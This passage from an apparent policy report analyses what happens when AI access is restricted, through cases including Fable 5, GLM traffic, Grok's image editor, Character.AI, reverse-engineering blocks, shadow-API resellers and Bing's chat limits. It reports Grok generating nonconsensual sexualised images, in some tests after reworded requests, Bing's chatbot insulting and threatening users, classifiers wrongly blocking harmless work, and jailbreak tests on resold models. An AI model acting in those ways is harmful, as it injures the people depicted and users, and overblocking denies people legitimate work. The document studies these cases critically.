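The merge rate is a crude measure, however. More than 90% of these pull requests were merged whichever model people had, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged their own changes 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore usually means only that the developer was satisfied, and the developer may have accepted worse code or spent extra time fixing it.

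Still, the study is decent evidence that Opus 4.8 was an adequate substitute for everyday coding. That supports sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, because harmless users may lose little. The study doesn't show that the weaker model would be adequate for an attacker. The restriction on Fable 5 is aimed at tasks near the top of its ability, and hardly any of the pull requests Hua counted would have been that hard.

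### Why so few went straight back

The fall from 82.3% to 26.9% does not show that a short interruption drives users away permanently, because Fable 5 was a different product when it returned.

Until July 7, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy usage credits for it. Hua's last period ran from July 2 to 15, so for more than half of it Fable 5 cost extra while Opus 4.8 didn't. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8, so developers who wanted and had paid for Fable 5 could still get answers from the older model. Anthropic had also released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and the July 4 holiday fell within Hua's last period.

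Part of the fall comes from how the study counts. After the return, 33.7% of labelled pull requests didn't name a model, and most of these came from one developer whose custom label mentioned only Claude. Among the pull requests that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%.

The 82.3% is also inflated. Hua chose the 297 because they had used Fable 5 during its first three days, so they were people trying out a new model that week. Some would have gone back to Opus 4.8 in July even without the government's intervention, either because the novelty wore off or because the older model was cheaper. The controls can't correct for this, since none of them had started using Fable 5.

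Many users do appear to have returned to Fable 5, judging by other figures in Hua's paper. To compare merge rates, Hua collected public pull requests that named either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on two days in June and on seven Wednesdays from July 8 to August 19. Even if all the June pull requests named Fable 5, at least 37% of the Wednesday ones did too. These figures cover all users, not just the original 297, and some of those users may have been new to the model.

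Anthropic then relaxed the limits, including Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans from July 20 at 50% of the plans' limits. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, attributes the change in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison had argued that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. According to Willison, Anthropic had originally planned to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity, not because of the order. A developer that tightens a restriction and raises a price in the same week will struggle to tell which change its users disliked.

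### Did the order send users to a Chinese model?

Traffic on OpenRouter can show moves to competitors, which GitHub labels can't. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software can use hundreds of models from different companies through one account, so switching to another company's model can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file.

During the suspension, several news outlets reported that developers were turning to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The most detailed figures come from a blog post, *Quantitative Analysis*, which used OpenRouter's data on prompt tokens. Companies measure and bill AI use in tokens, which are word fragments, and prompt tokens are the ones users send.

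| Share of prompt tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM (Zhipu) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% while GLM's rose from 0 to 6.7%, and the blog post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. GLM's starting share can't have been 0, because the post's daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, just under 2% of the total. GLM's share therefore rose from about 2% to about 7% in two weeks.

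#### Timing

The timing of GLM's rise in traffic fits the release of GLM-5.2 far better than the order that removed Fable 5. On June 13, 14 and 15, the first three full days without Fable 5, GLM handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. The first two days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic jumped on Tuesday, June 16, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and had reached 600 billion tokens by Wednesday.

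GLM-5.2 could also have attracted users in any month because of its coding performance and low price. It came second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding tasks that last several hours, according to the newsletter *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists its prices per million tokens as $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25, and Fable 5 costs $10 and $50.

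#### The trend before June

The combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had already fallen from 55% in January to 33% in June, or about one percentage point a week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. In the blog post's table, their share fell from 33.0% in the first week of June to 29.4% in the last, a drop of 3.6 points in three weeks. The earlier trend alone would account for about three of those points.

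The companies that the order didn't apply to are an even better comparison. Google lost 3.2 points over those three weeks and DeepSeek lost 6.8, while Anthropic, whose best model was offline for most of that time, lost 1.5.

About half of Anthropic's 3.1-point fall in share only reversed the gain from Fable 5's launch, because the fall is measured from the launch week. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in that week to 5.63 trillion, but it had been around 4.6 trillion before the launch. The company therefore ended June with roughly a fifth more traffic than it began with.

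The order may still have had an effect. If Fable 5 had stayed available, Anthropic might have kept its launch gain and added to it. Users may also have been more willing to try GLM-5.2 after seeing a government switch off its rival overnight. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told Hürriyet Daily News that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. The order may well have sped up moves that price and quality were causing anyway. But the numbers don't support the claim that it caused GLM's rise. A developer that looked only at the two headline figures would badly overestimate how many users a restriction had driven away.

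#### Tokens and money

In the last week of June, GLM handled a bit over 2 trillion prompt tokens, 38% as many as Anthropic, but by a rough calculation its customers spent only about a tenth as much. GLM's tokens would have cost about $3 million at the list price of GLM-5.2, while Anthropic's 5.63 trillion would have cost about $28 million at the price of Opus 4.8. The true gap is probably smaller, since many people use cheaper Claude models and both companies' customers may get discounts. The calculation also leaves out output tokens.

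Tokens don't measure the amount of work very well either. According to the blog post, a typical task takes about 42,000 tokens with GLM-5.2, about 41,000 with Opus 4.8, and 16,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a developer moved from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 and did the same work, OpenAI would gain less than half the tokens Anthropic lost. Displacement to OpenAI could therefore have been larger than the table suggests.

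A model's share can also fall while its usage grows rapidly. Taboga estimates that the closed models of four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their weekly volume nearly tripled over the same period, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens. Most of the new traffic went to cheaper models, and some of it probably came from tasks that nobody would have paid Fable 5's prices for. Such tasks raise GLM's share even if no user leaves Anthropic.

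OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Its customers are mostly people who like having several models available. Its data don't include people who use Claude through a subscription or a company's cloud contract, and those users find it harder to switch models.

### What keeps users where they are

Taboga lists what makes it hard to leave an AI company. Users lose their chat history and any personalisation based on it. They have already set up permissions for coding agents and connected them to their own systems. Companies have written libraries of prompts and tests to suit one model's behaviour. A programmer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 faced almost none of these difficulties, while one who moved to GLM-5.2 outside OpenRouter might have faced most of them.

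Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 as evidence that such costs matter. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, although open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at $0.23 per million. Taboga infers that users were paying for reliability, integration and not having to migrate.

Switching costs should be low on OpenRouter, though, since it is designed to remove them. The premium there may have more to do with quality, because the last 10% of performance can decide whether an agent finishes a long task or ruins it halfway through. By July 2026 many users had moved, as the fall to 23% shows, so whatever kept them from switching in 2025 no longer did once open models became good enough. Lindy, a startup that Taboga mentions, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several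 million dollars.

A blocked feature gives users a reason to leave only for the tasks it affects, whereas a high price gives them a reason to leave for every task. Someone whose work is blocked by a classifier once a month is unlikely to rebuild a whole workflow, but could easily open a second account elsewhere for that one task and remain a customer for the rest. This may be the most common response to a partial restriction, but neither Hua's data nor OpenRouter's would show it clearly.

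#### Why some people run models themselves

Much of the traffic to open-weight models on OpenRouter still passes through a company's servers, where somebody could in principle monitor it. The number of users who download a model and run it privately matters more for safety.

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied people who had done so. They collected more than 52,000 posts written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware. They sorted the posts by topic with software, then closely read 134 of them along with 2,270 comments.

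Members wanted control above all. One complained that unannounced changes to a company's API had broken their workflows. Others wanted to keep private data on their own machines, including one who used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Cost mattered for heavy use. One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens had used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 for the cheapest API.

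Safety filters were another reason. Members called them paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used models without filters for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. So restrictions push some people toward private models, but a developer worried about weapons or cyberattacks would have no interest in stopping most of the uses members described to each other.

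The same members described good reasons not to run models locally. Installation was difficult, the tools were scattered and badly documented, and open models lagged behind closed ones in general ability and in languages other than English. One member calculated that a computer able to run models locally would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than paying OpenAI's prices.

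Lee and colleagues can't say how common any of these motives is. They read a small sample of posts from a forum of enthusiasts, who had mostly made their choice already. People who gave up after reading the installation instructions are unlikely to post there. The posts also end well before GLM-5.2, and open models have since closed much of the gap in ability. The hardware problem has probably grown for the best open-weight models, which are now far too large for a home computer. An ordinary user who loses a feature is therefore much more likely to switch to another hosted model than to a private one.

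## Reports on features, age groups and regions that were closed off

The withdrawals of ChatGPT and Fable 5 took away whole models. Other restrictions close a single feature or shut out one age group or region, and most of the evidence on these comes from journalists, regulators and campaigners who looked at one particular case. The best documented case is the image editor of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because Grok posted many of its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them.

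### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photos of real women, and some children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. On December 23 and 24, xAI, which belongs to the same corporate group as X, had rolled out a button on X that let people edit other users' pictures with Grok. Requests rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

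Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an analysis by The New York Times. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at just over three million, but it also included men and children and started counting two days earlier.

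The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways users could reach the image tools. The limits that X and xAI introduced in January were not the same for all three.

| Way in | Who sees the image | From about January 9 | From about January 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the @Grok account in a public thread on X | Anyone who can see the thread | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, and no editing of real people into revealing clothing |
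| Grok's chat window inside X | The user, unless they share a link | Open to free users | Same block on such edits, according to xAI |
| Grok's own app and website | The user, unless they share a link | Open to free users | Same block on such edits, according to xAI |

#### The first limit

TechSpot reported that the January 9 limit stopped free users only when they asked for images in a public reply. They could still edit pictures through X's desktop site and its phone app. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app also continued to make images for users without a subscription, so blocked users could get around the limit without a clever prompt or a false account.

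One argument for letting subscribers keep using the tool was that xAI has their card details and could identify anyone who misused it. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that this wasn't convincing because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods, though neither side had figures.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, gives some idea of how far the limit could have reduced the number of public images. Verified users, roughly those with a paid subscription, made 22% of these images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users carried on at the same rate and nobody subscribed to get the feature back, the number would have fallen by 78%. AI Forensics complains that X "monetized the restriction", and some free users may well have paid, but it didn't count them.

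#### How far public images fell

In AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 images that @Grok posted between December 25 and January 1, 53% showed people in minimal attire. On January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%.

Most of this large fall came before January 14, when X announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothing. The paywall alone doesn't obviously explain the fall either, since a paywall reduces the number of images more than it changes what they show. The most likely explanation is an earlier block. xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that on January 8 it had stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people, and that it extended this to the other two routes on January 14. Subscribers might also have become more careful once their names were attached to the requests.

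AI Forensics measured shares, but the number of abusive images also depends on the total number of images. If that total fell by 78% and the share showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images in public replies fell by about 96%. The 96% figure is only an illustration, because Conger and colleagues write that the first limit cut the number of images "significantly" but give no count for the days after it. Minimal attire is also a rough measure of abuse, because it includes bikini pictures that people requested of themselves and misses humiliating edits that leave the person fully dressed.

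X itself gave a less favorable figure, telling the commissioner in March that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X hadn't given the original total, so nobody could work out how many images remained. The two figures may not conflict, since X could have been counting a narrower set of violations or comparing different weeks.

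#### What the tests found

The Verge then tested X and Grok with free accounts in the UK and found that they could still produce sexualised edits of women, often by rewording the request, according to TechSpot. X had promised to block such images in some regions, including the UK. Because the block failed there, users apparently didn't need a VPN, the usual way around age checks on pornography sites.

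Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another reporter's test with photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes from the images for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website. The website didn't require an account, which undermines the idea that payment details would identify abusers.

The largest test is in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked Grok to show the people in provocative or humiliating poses. They usually invented a story in which the person hadn't agreed. The Irish Examiner carried the report as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which gives these results.

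| Dates (2026) | Requests | Grok produced a sexualised image |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Grok replied that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases. The drop in compliance from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, because there were so few requests. The first batch also overlapped with the days when xAI was introducing its block, so the second batch is a fairer test of the block. Grok still complied with two-thirds of those requests, two weeks after the date xAI gave for covering every route.

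These success rates come from requests that reporters designed, so they don't show how often ordinary users' attempts succeeded. The reporters also did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Grok may have handled differently.

Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Users whom X turned away would therefore have found these rivals a poor substitute in January. Smaller tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, but Conger and colleagues quote the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate as saying none had Grok's reach or ease of use.

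#### Private images

The public count does not cover pictures that people made in the chat window, in the app or on the website. xAI told the commissioner it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful images its standalone service had produced. It also gave no measure of how well its new safeguards worked there.

On January 19, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics also found users could get past the limits on X by using the website or Grok Imagine, the image and video tool. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, Grok replied that xAI had blocked such pictures. A chatbot's description of its own limits is weaker evidence than tests in which other people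 got the pictures.

The 2,000 conversations show that sexual use continued, but not that it moved from public replies on X to the private app. xAI openly allowed adult content of invented people in its "spicy" mode, so much of what AI Forensics saw may not have broken any rule. AI Forensics also gives no comparable figure from before January, so the sample could look the same whether many people had moved or none had.

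Whether the limits did any good depends a lot on how much worse a public image is than a private one. In AI Forensics' data, 95% of the posts that called on @Grok were replies to somebody else's post. The woman in the photograph often saw the result under her own picture, and so did everyone following the thread. With a private image, neither happens unless the user shares it. In the accounting formula, h_w was probably below 1 for a use that moved from a public reply to the private app, so even very high leakage would have left a real reduction in harm. But the private tool made far more explicit material than @Grok did, including full nudity, and a user could download it and post it on X.

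Later reports suggest the filters improved. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarised a WIRED review of hundreds of public links on Grok's website that found dozens of highly sexualised fakes of real women. But researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced "undress" images of real people, and fewer were appearing on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation, which is good evidence that it was stopping some of them. xAI had also banned free users from making images in the Imagine part of its standalone service, which it had left open in January.

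#### Regulators and the open routes

The law treated the public and private tools differently, much as X's first limit had. AI Forensics points out that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X as a very large platform but didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in its investigation of X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. A company facing legal pressure mainly over its public tool has good reason to fix that tool first.

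The Canadian commissioner recommended that both companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, and in June the commissioner recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in October.

### Character.AI and users under 18

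While X left its editor available through other routes, Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, tried to completely close off open-ended chats to users under 18. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that these users would lose the chats by November 25, 2025, but could still make videos, stories and streams with their characters. During the four weeks before the deadline, the company limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually.

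The company was facing several lawsuits over young users, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide. It had already tried to make the feature safer with parental controls and stricter content filters. It judged that it hadn't succeeded and closed the feature to the people it was most worried about.

#### Who counts as under 18

Character.AI announced an age-assurance system to sort users into age brackets. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the company hadn't explained how it would verify users' ages or protect their privacy while doing so.

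A system that judges users' ages can make two kinds of error. A 15-year-old classified as an adult keeps chatting on the same service, which is a workaround even if unintended. An adult classified as a minor loses a lawful feature and may leave. The company could reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Without both error rates, outsiders can't tell how many minors the ban reached, let alone where those minors went.

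#### What the teenagers lost

Blake, Velloso and Carter spent more than eight months in Character.AI's official community on the chat platform Discord and analysed 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17. Their paper, *How do teens really use AI companions?*, describes three broad purposes. Some teenagers wanted comfort, such as a pep talk from a comic-book character before a maths test. Others wrote stories, and one had produced a three-book saga through conversations with characters. A third group tried out identities or replayed difficult relationships from their own lives.

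Some of these uses should be much easier to move than others. Any general chatbot can help with a saga. A character that a teenager has confided in for a year is harder to replace, but that teenager also has the strongest reason to look for a replacement. Jain was also concerned that the company hadn't addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off emotionally dependent young users. If the most attached teenagers were both the most at risk and the most determined to continue, the ban would have stopped the harmless uses first. Blake and colleagues' posts can't show whether this happened, because they come from an enthusiasts' forum where 59% of the young posters had built their own characters.

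Many teenagers probably had access to another chatbot. Blake and colleagues cite three in ten US teenagers using AI daily, mostly for information, homework and fun, with 12% using it for emotional support or advice. The US Federal Trade Commission was examining seven companies, including OpenAI, over their chatbots' effects on children, so it was not assuming that the alternatives were safe.

#### No count of where they went

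Matt Navarra, a social media expert, told the BBC that the company's challenge would be to keep teenagers interested so that they didn't move to less safe alternatives (BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). This prediction is plausible. Nolan and the BBC wrote when the company announced the ban, before it took effect, and Blake and colleagues stopped collecting posts eight months before the ban. None of them measured displacement.

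The ban would suit a proper study because it had a published date and a sharp age limit. A researcher with app data could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after November 25 to see whether the younger group's time on other chatbots rose. The gradual reduction in chat time would blur the date somewhat. False birthdays would be a bigger problem, since a 17-year-old who had registered as an adult would be in the wrong group. The panel that Brown and colleagues used to study pornography sites wouldn't help, because it includes only adults.

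### Coding assistants and reverse engineering

Some of the people who lost access in autumn 2026 had done nothing their provider wanted to stop. They were using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, for reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product functions, often by turning a program back into readable code. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people who put new operating systems on their smart TVs, removed advertising that tracked them, or revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned.

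By early November, several of the hobbyists were running into safety checks in Claude Code. Members of a Discord group for the hobby wrote that Claude was refusing to decompile anything. OpenAI had banned the account of one person who used Codex on Samsung TVs, citing its rules on "cyber abuse", and other users reported warnings or restrictions. The rest of both products stayed open, at least to people who kept their accounts.

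Attackers also reverse engineer programs to find flaws they can exploit, so a hobbyist's request about a TV could easily fall within the safety margin of Anthropic's classifiers. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks on Codex were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering, and that a fix was coming. Koebler instead thinks big AI companies are protecting other big companies from customers who want control of their own devices. The bans fit either account, but Gogineni's is easier to check, because if he is right, the blocks on Codex should become rarer without any change in the rules.

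#### Why harmless users leave first

Harmless users can outnumber attackers among the people a restriction drives away, even if the classifier is fairly good. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant for reverse engineering, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are harmless hobbyists. A classifier that blocks 90% of the attackers and 10% of the hobbyists will block 90 attackers and 990 hobbyists. If every blocked attacker moves to another model but only a third of the blocked hobbyists do, 90 attackers and 330 hobbyists leave, so nearly four out of five of the people displaced are harmless.

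Bans displace more use than blocks do, because a banned user has to take every task elsewhere, not just the blocked one. A developer that suspends accounts based on a classifier with many false alarms pushes out people who would otherwise have remained customers, and it can no longer monitor their ordinary traffic.

The hobbyists Koebler describes said they were starting to look for models where nobody would disable their accounts. Koebler expects the practice to move to open-weight models that people run locally, which would put it out of reach of many who could benefit. That fits the motives of r/LocalLLaMA forum members, who valued control above all. People who replace the operating system on a television are also better equipped than most to install a language model, while ordinary users with a broken baby monitor would more likely give up.

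A hobbyist who moves to another model does little harm directly. But hobbyists like these write tools and guides that attackers could also use, so a delayed effect like the one in the OxyContin studies is possible here. There is no sign of it yet, and Koebler gives no numbers for how many people the companies blocked, how many left or which models they chose. Some people who said on Reddit that they were moving to a local model may not have done so.

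### Resellers in blocked regions

AI companies also close off whole regions. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Resellers offer access there through what *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. They use their own credentials to sell access to a restricted model in places where the developer doesn't sell it, and they don't disclose how they reach the model. The paper excludes Microsoft's Azure and marketplaces such as OpenRouter because they publish their arrangements.

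#### How many researchers used them

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in the code that scientists publish with their papers. They started with 2,113 papers with code from two large 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API. In 21 of these (23%), the code pointed to a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for these shadow APIs' addresses, added any new ones they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They ended up with 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where the models' developers restrict access.

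This is solid evidence that some researchers get around regional limits, since the addresses appear in public code, but it doesn't show how often restricted researchers do so. The 92 projects include researchers in the United States and Europe whom no regional limit affected, which makes the share look lower than it was among restricted researchers. Researchers who gave up or used a Chinese model instead aren't counted among the 92 as blocked. Some buyers also wanted a lower price or an easier way to pay. Resellers offer DeepSeek's models too, which a researcher in China could buy directly from DeepSeek, so regional blocks can't be the only reason for the trade.

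#### What the buyers received

In the second half of the study, Zhang and colleagues checked whether customers got the model they had paid for. Between September and December 2025, they tested 24 endpoints (addresses each advertised as serving one particular model), covering the same eight models at three popular resellers. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the style of its answers with the styles of known models, a method called fingerprinting.

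Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one on the label. Another three matched the right model but less closely than they should have. The results are varied, though Zhang and colleagues stress the cases where a cheap model replaced an expensive one.

| Model the customer paid for | Model the answers resembled | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
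| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason step by step | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

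Six of the eleven look like downgrades, while four customers apparently received a newer or larger model than they had ordered. A reseller has little to gain from supplying a more expensive model, so some of these mismatches may be fingerprinting errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running, it raised a false alarm 3% of the time. That rate would suggest about one error or none among the 24, but six endpoints can't cover everything a reseller might do to a model.

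The most striking match, and the hardest to believe, was between two resellers' "GPT-5" and GLM-4-9B. The resellers' model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small model should have done far worse. They suggest that a substitute may keep up with the claimed model on standard tests, but it seems at least as likely that the fingerprint was wrong or that the resellers sent different requests to different models.

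An endpoint can also provide the right model but with worse performance. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check, but its accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for nearly all of the average loss of 15 to 17 points they report on medical and legal questions. Price did not indicate quality. One reseller charged the official rate for its doubtful GPT-5 and about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

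#### What this does to leakage

A customer who buys "GPT-5" and receives a small open-weight model has moved to a poor substitute, though they believe they have found a workaround. Because of this fraud, a developer that counted shadow-API customers as people still using its model would overestimate how much of the restricted capability was reaching users and underestimate how effective the regional limit was.

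Still, 13 of the 24 endpoints matched the right model, including one reseller's GPT-5, so a determined buyer could find a genuine model by comparing resellers. Zhang and colleagues mention new websites that could help buyers test whether a reseller's model is genuine.

Resold models weren't reliably more dangerous than the originals. When Zhang and colleagues tried known jailbreaks, the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than Google's own version, scoring about 0.67 instead of 0.90 with the most effective method. With another method, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as the official version, but the increase was only from 0.02 to 0.04. A larger problem may be that the developer sees the reseller's account and not the people using it. Hundreds of customers could share a single credential, which would hide the patterns a developer looks for when individual requests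 seem innocent. Zhang and colleagues didn't study this. Their sample also consists of scientists who publish their code, which criminal customers are unlikely to do.

### What single cases can't establish

Calculating leakage requires knowing how many uses the developer restricted. In the Grok case, that total exists only for public images, and in the other three cases nobody reported one. Reuters' 67% is a share of requests that reporters wrote, and the 46% figure for endpoints with the wrong model is a share of endpoints that researchers chose, so neither is a leakage rate.

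Even accurate counts from before and after a restriction wouldn't isolate its effect, because too much else changes at the same time. In January 2026, X introduced a paywall and new filters within a week, while several governments opened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and newspapers told millions of readers what it could do. The fashion for bikini pictures might also have faded on its own by February. To separate these effects, a researcher needs a comparison with something the restriction didn't affect.

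*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) attempts such a comparison for the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, in spring 2025. That spring, on April 28, the US House of Representatives also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against such images. The researchers tracked a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual pictures, and 86% of the posts they sampled were requests for fakes of real people. They compared the board with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other series that had followed a similar path before. Afterwards the board averaged about 3,294 more posts than its control, and the gap was still growing through May.

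The study concludes that the two events caused the increase. If so, it is a measured case of displacement from one forum to another, which none of the four AI cases provides. But 4chan had been offline from April 14 to 25, so the "after" period began within days of the site's return. The board had been running below its control before the outage, so the reversal is more striking, but the control is also a less reliable comparison. The board's departure from the control was the largest of the ten that the researchers compared, giving a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with ten comparisons. The two events also came too close together to separate their effects, so the data can't show whether people came to 4chan because their old forum had closed or because the news had reminded them that such pictures exist.

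## Limits imposed because the model itself misbehaves

Developers also restrict models that do harm nobody asked for, such as insulting a user or deleting the wrong files. Most people affected by such a limit have no harmful intent, and many have never seen the fault. They can still get around the limit, because they want to continue their work or conversation and will use any workaround available.

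The same leakage can have very different results depending on whether the harm comes from the users or from the model. An attacker takes the harmful plan to the next service, but a user who leaves a faulty model is no longer exposed to its fault. Suppose a developer restricts 100 uses that each do one unit of harm, and 20 continue by workaround, 50 move to a rival and 30 end. If the users are attackers and the rival's model serves them equally well, the restriction avoids 30 units of harm. If the harm comes from a fault in the developer's model, and the rival's model does a tenth as much harm through its own faults, the restriction avoids 75 units. Leakage is 70% in both cases, but in the second, the 50 uses that moved to the rival went roughly where the developer would have wanted.

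Workarounds are the bigger problem when the model is at fault. A user who works around the restriction is still using the faulty model, so h_w stays near 1, and it rises above 1 if the new route has less monitoring or fewer safeguards.

The figure of a tenth is the weak point in this reasoning. A developer that restricts its own model has found at least one fault in it, but perhaps nobody has looked for that fault in the rival's model. Companies also train their models in similar ways, so the rival's could well have the same fault. The same uncertainty applies to falling back to an older model, as Fable 5 does with blocked requests. A weaker model is safer against misuse because it can't do the task, but it is safer against misalignment only if it misbehaves less.

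### Bing's chat limits

Microsoft launched a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology in its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. More than a million people tried it in two weeks. Microsoft said most of them responded well, but the chatbot insulted some users or professed its love to them, according to O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press report, *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*. Other users recorded it threatening its supposed enemies with harm and lawsuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

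In its February 15 blog post *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft blamed long conversations for the model's misbehavior. After 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which one it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft thought such replies required a lot of prompting, so most people would never see them.

Two days later, in another post, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns (one question and one reply each) and limited users to 50 turns a day. It said the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began refusing to talk about itself.

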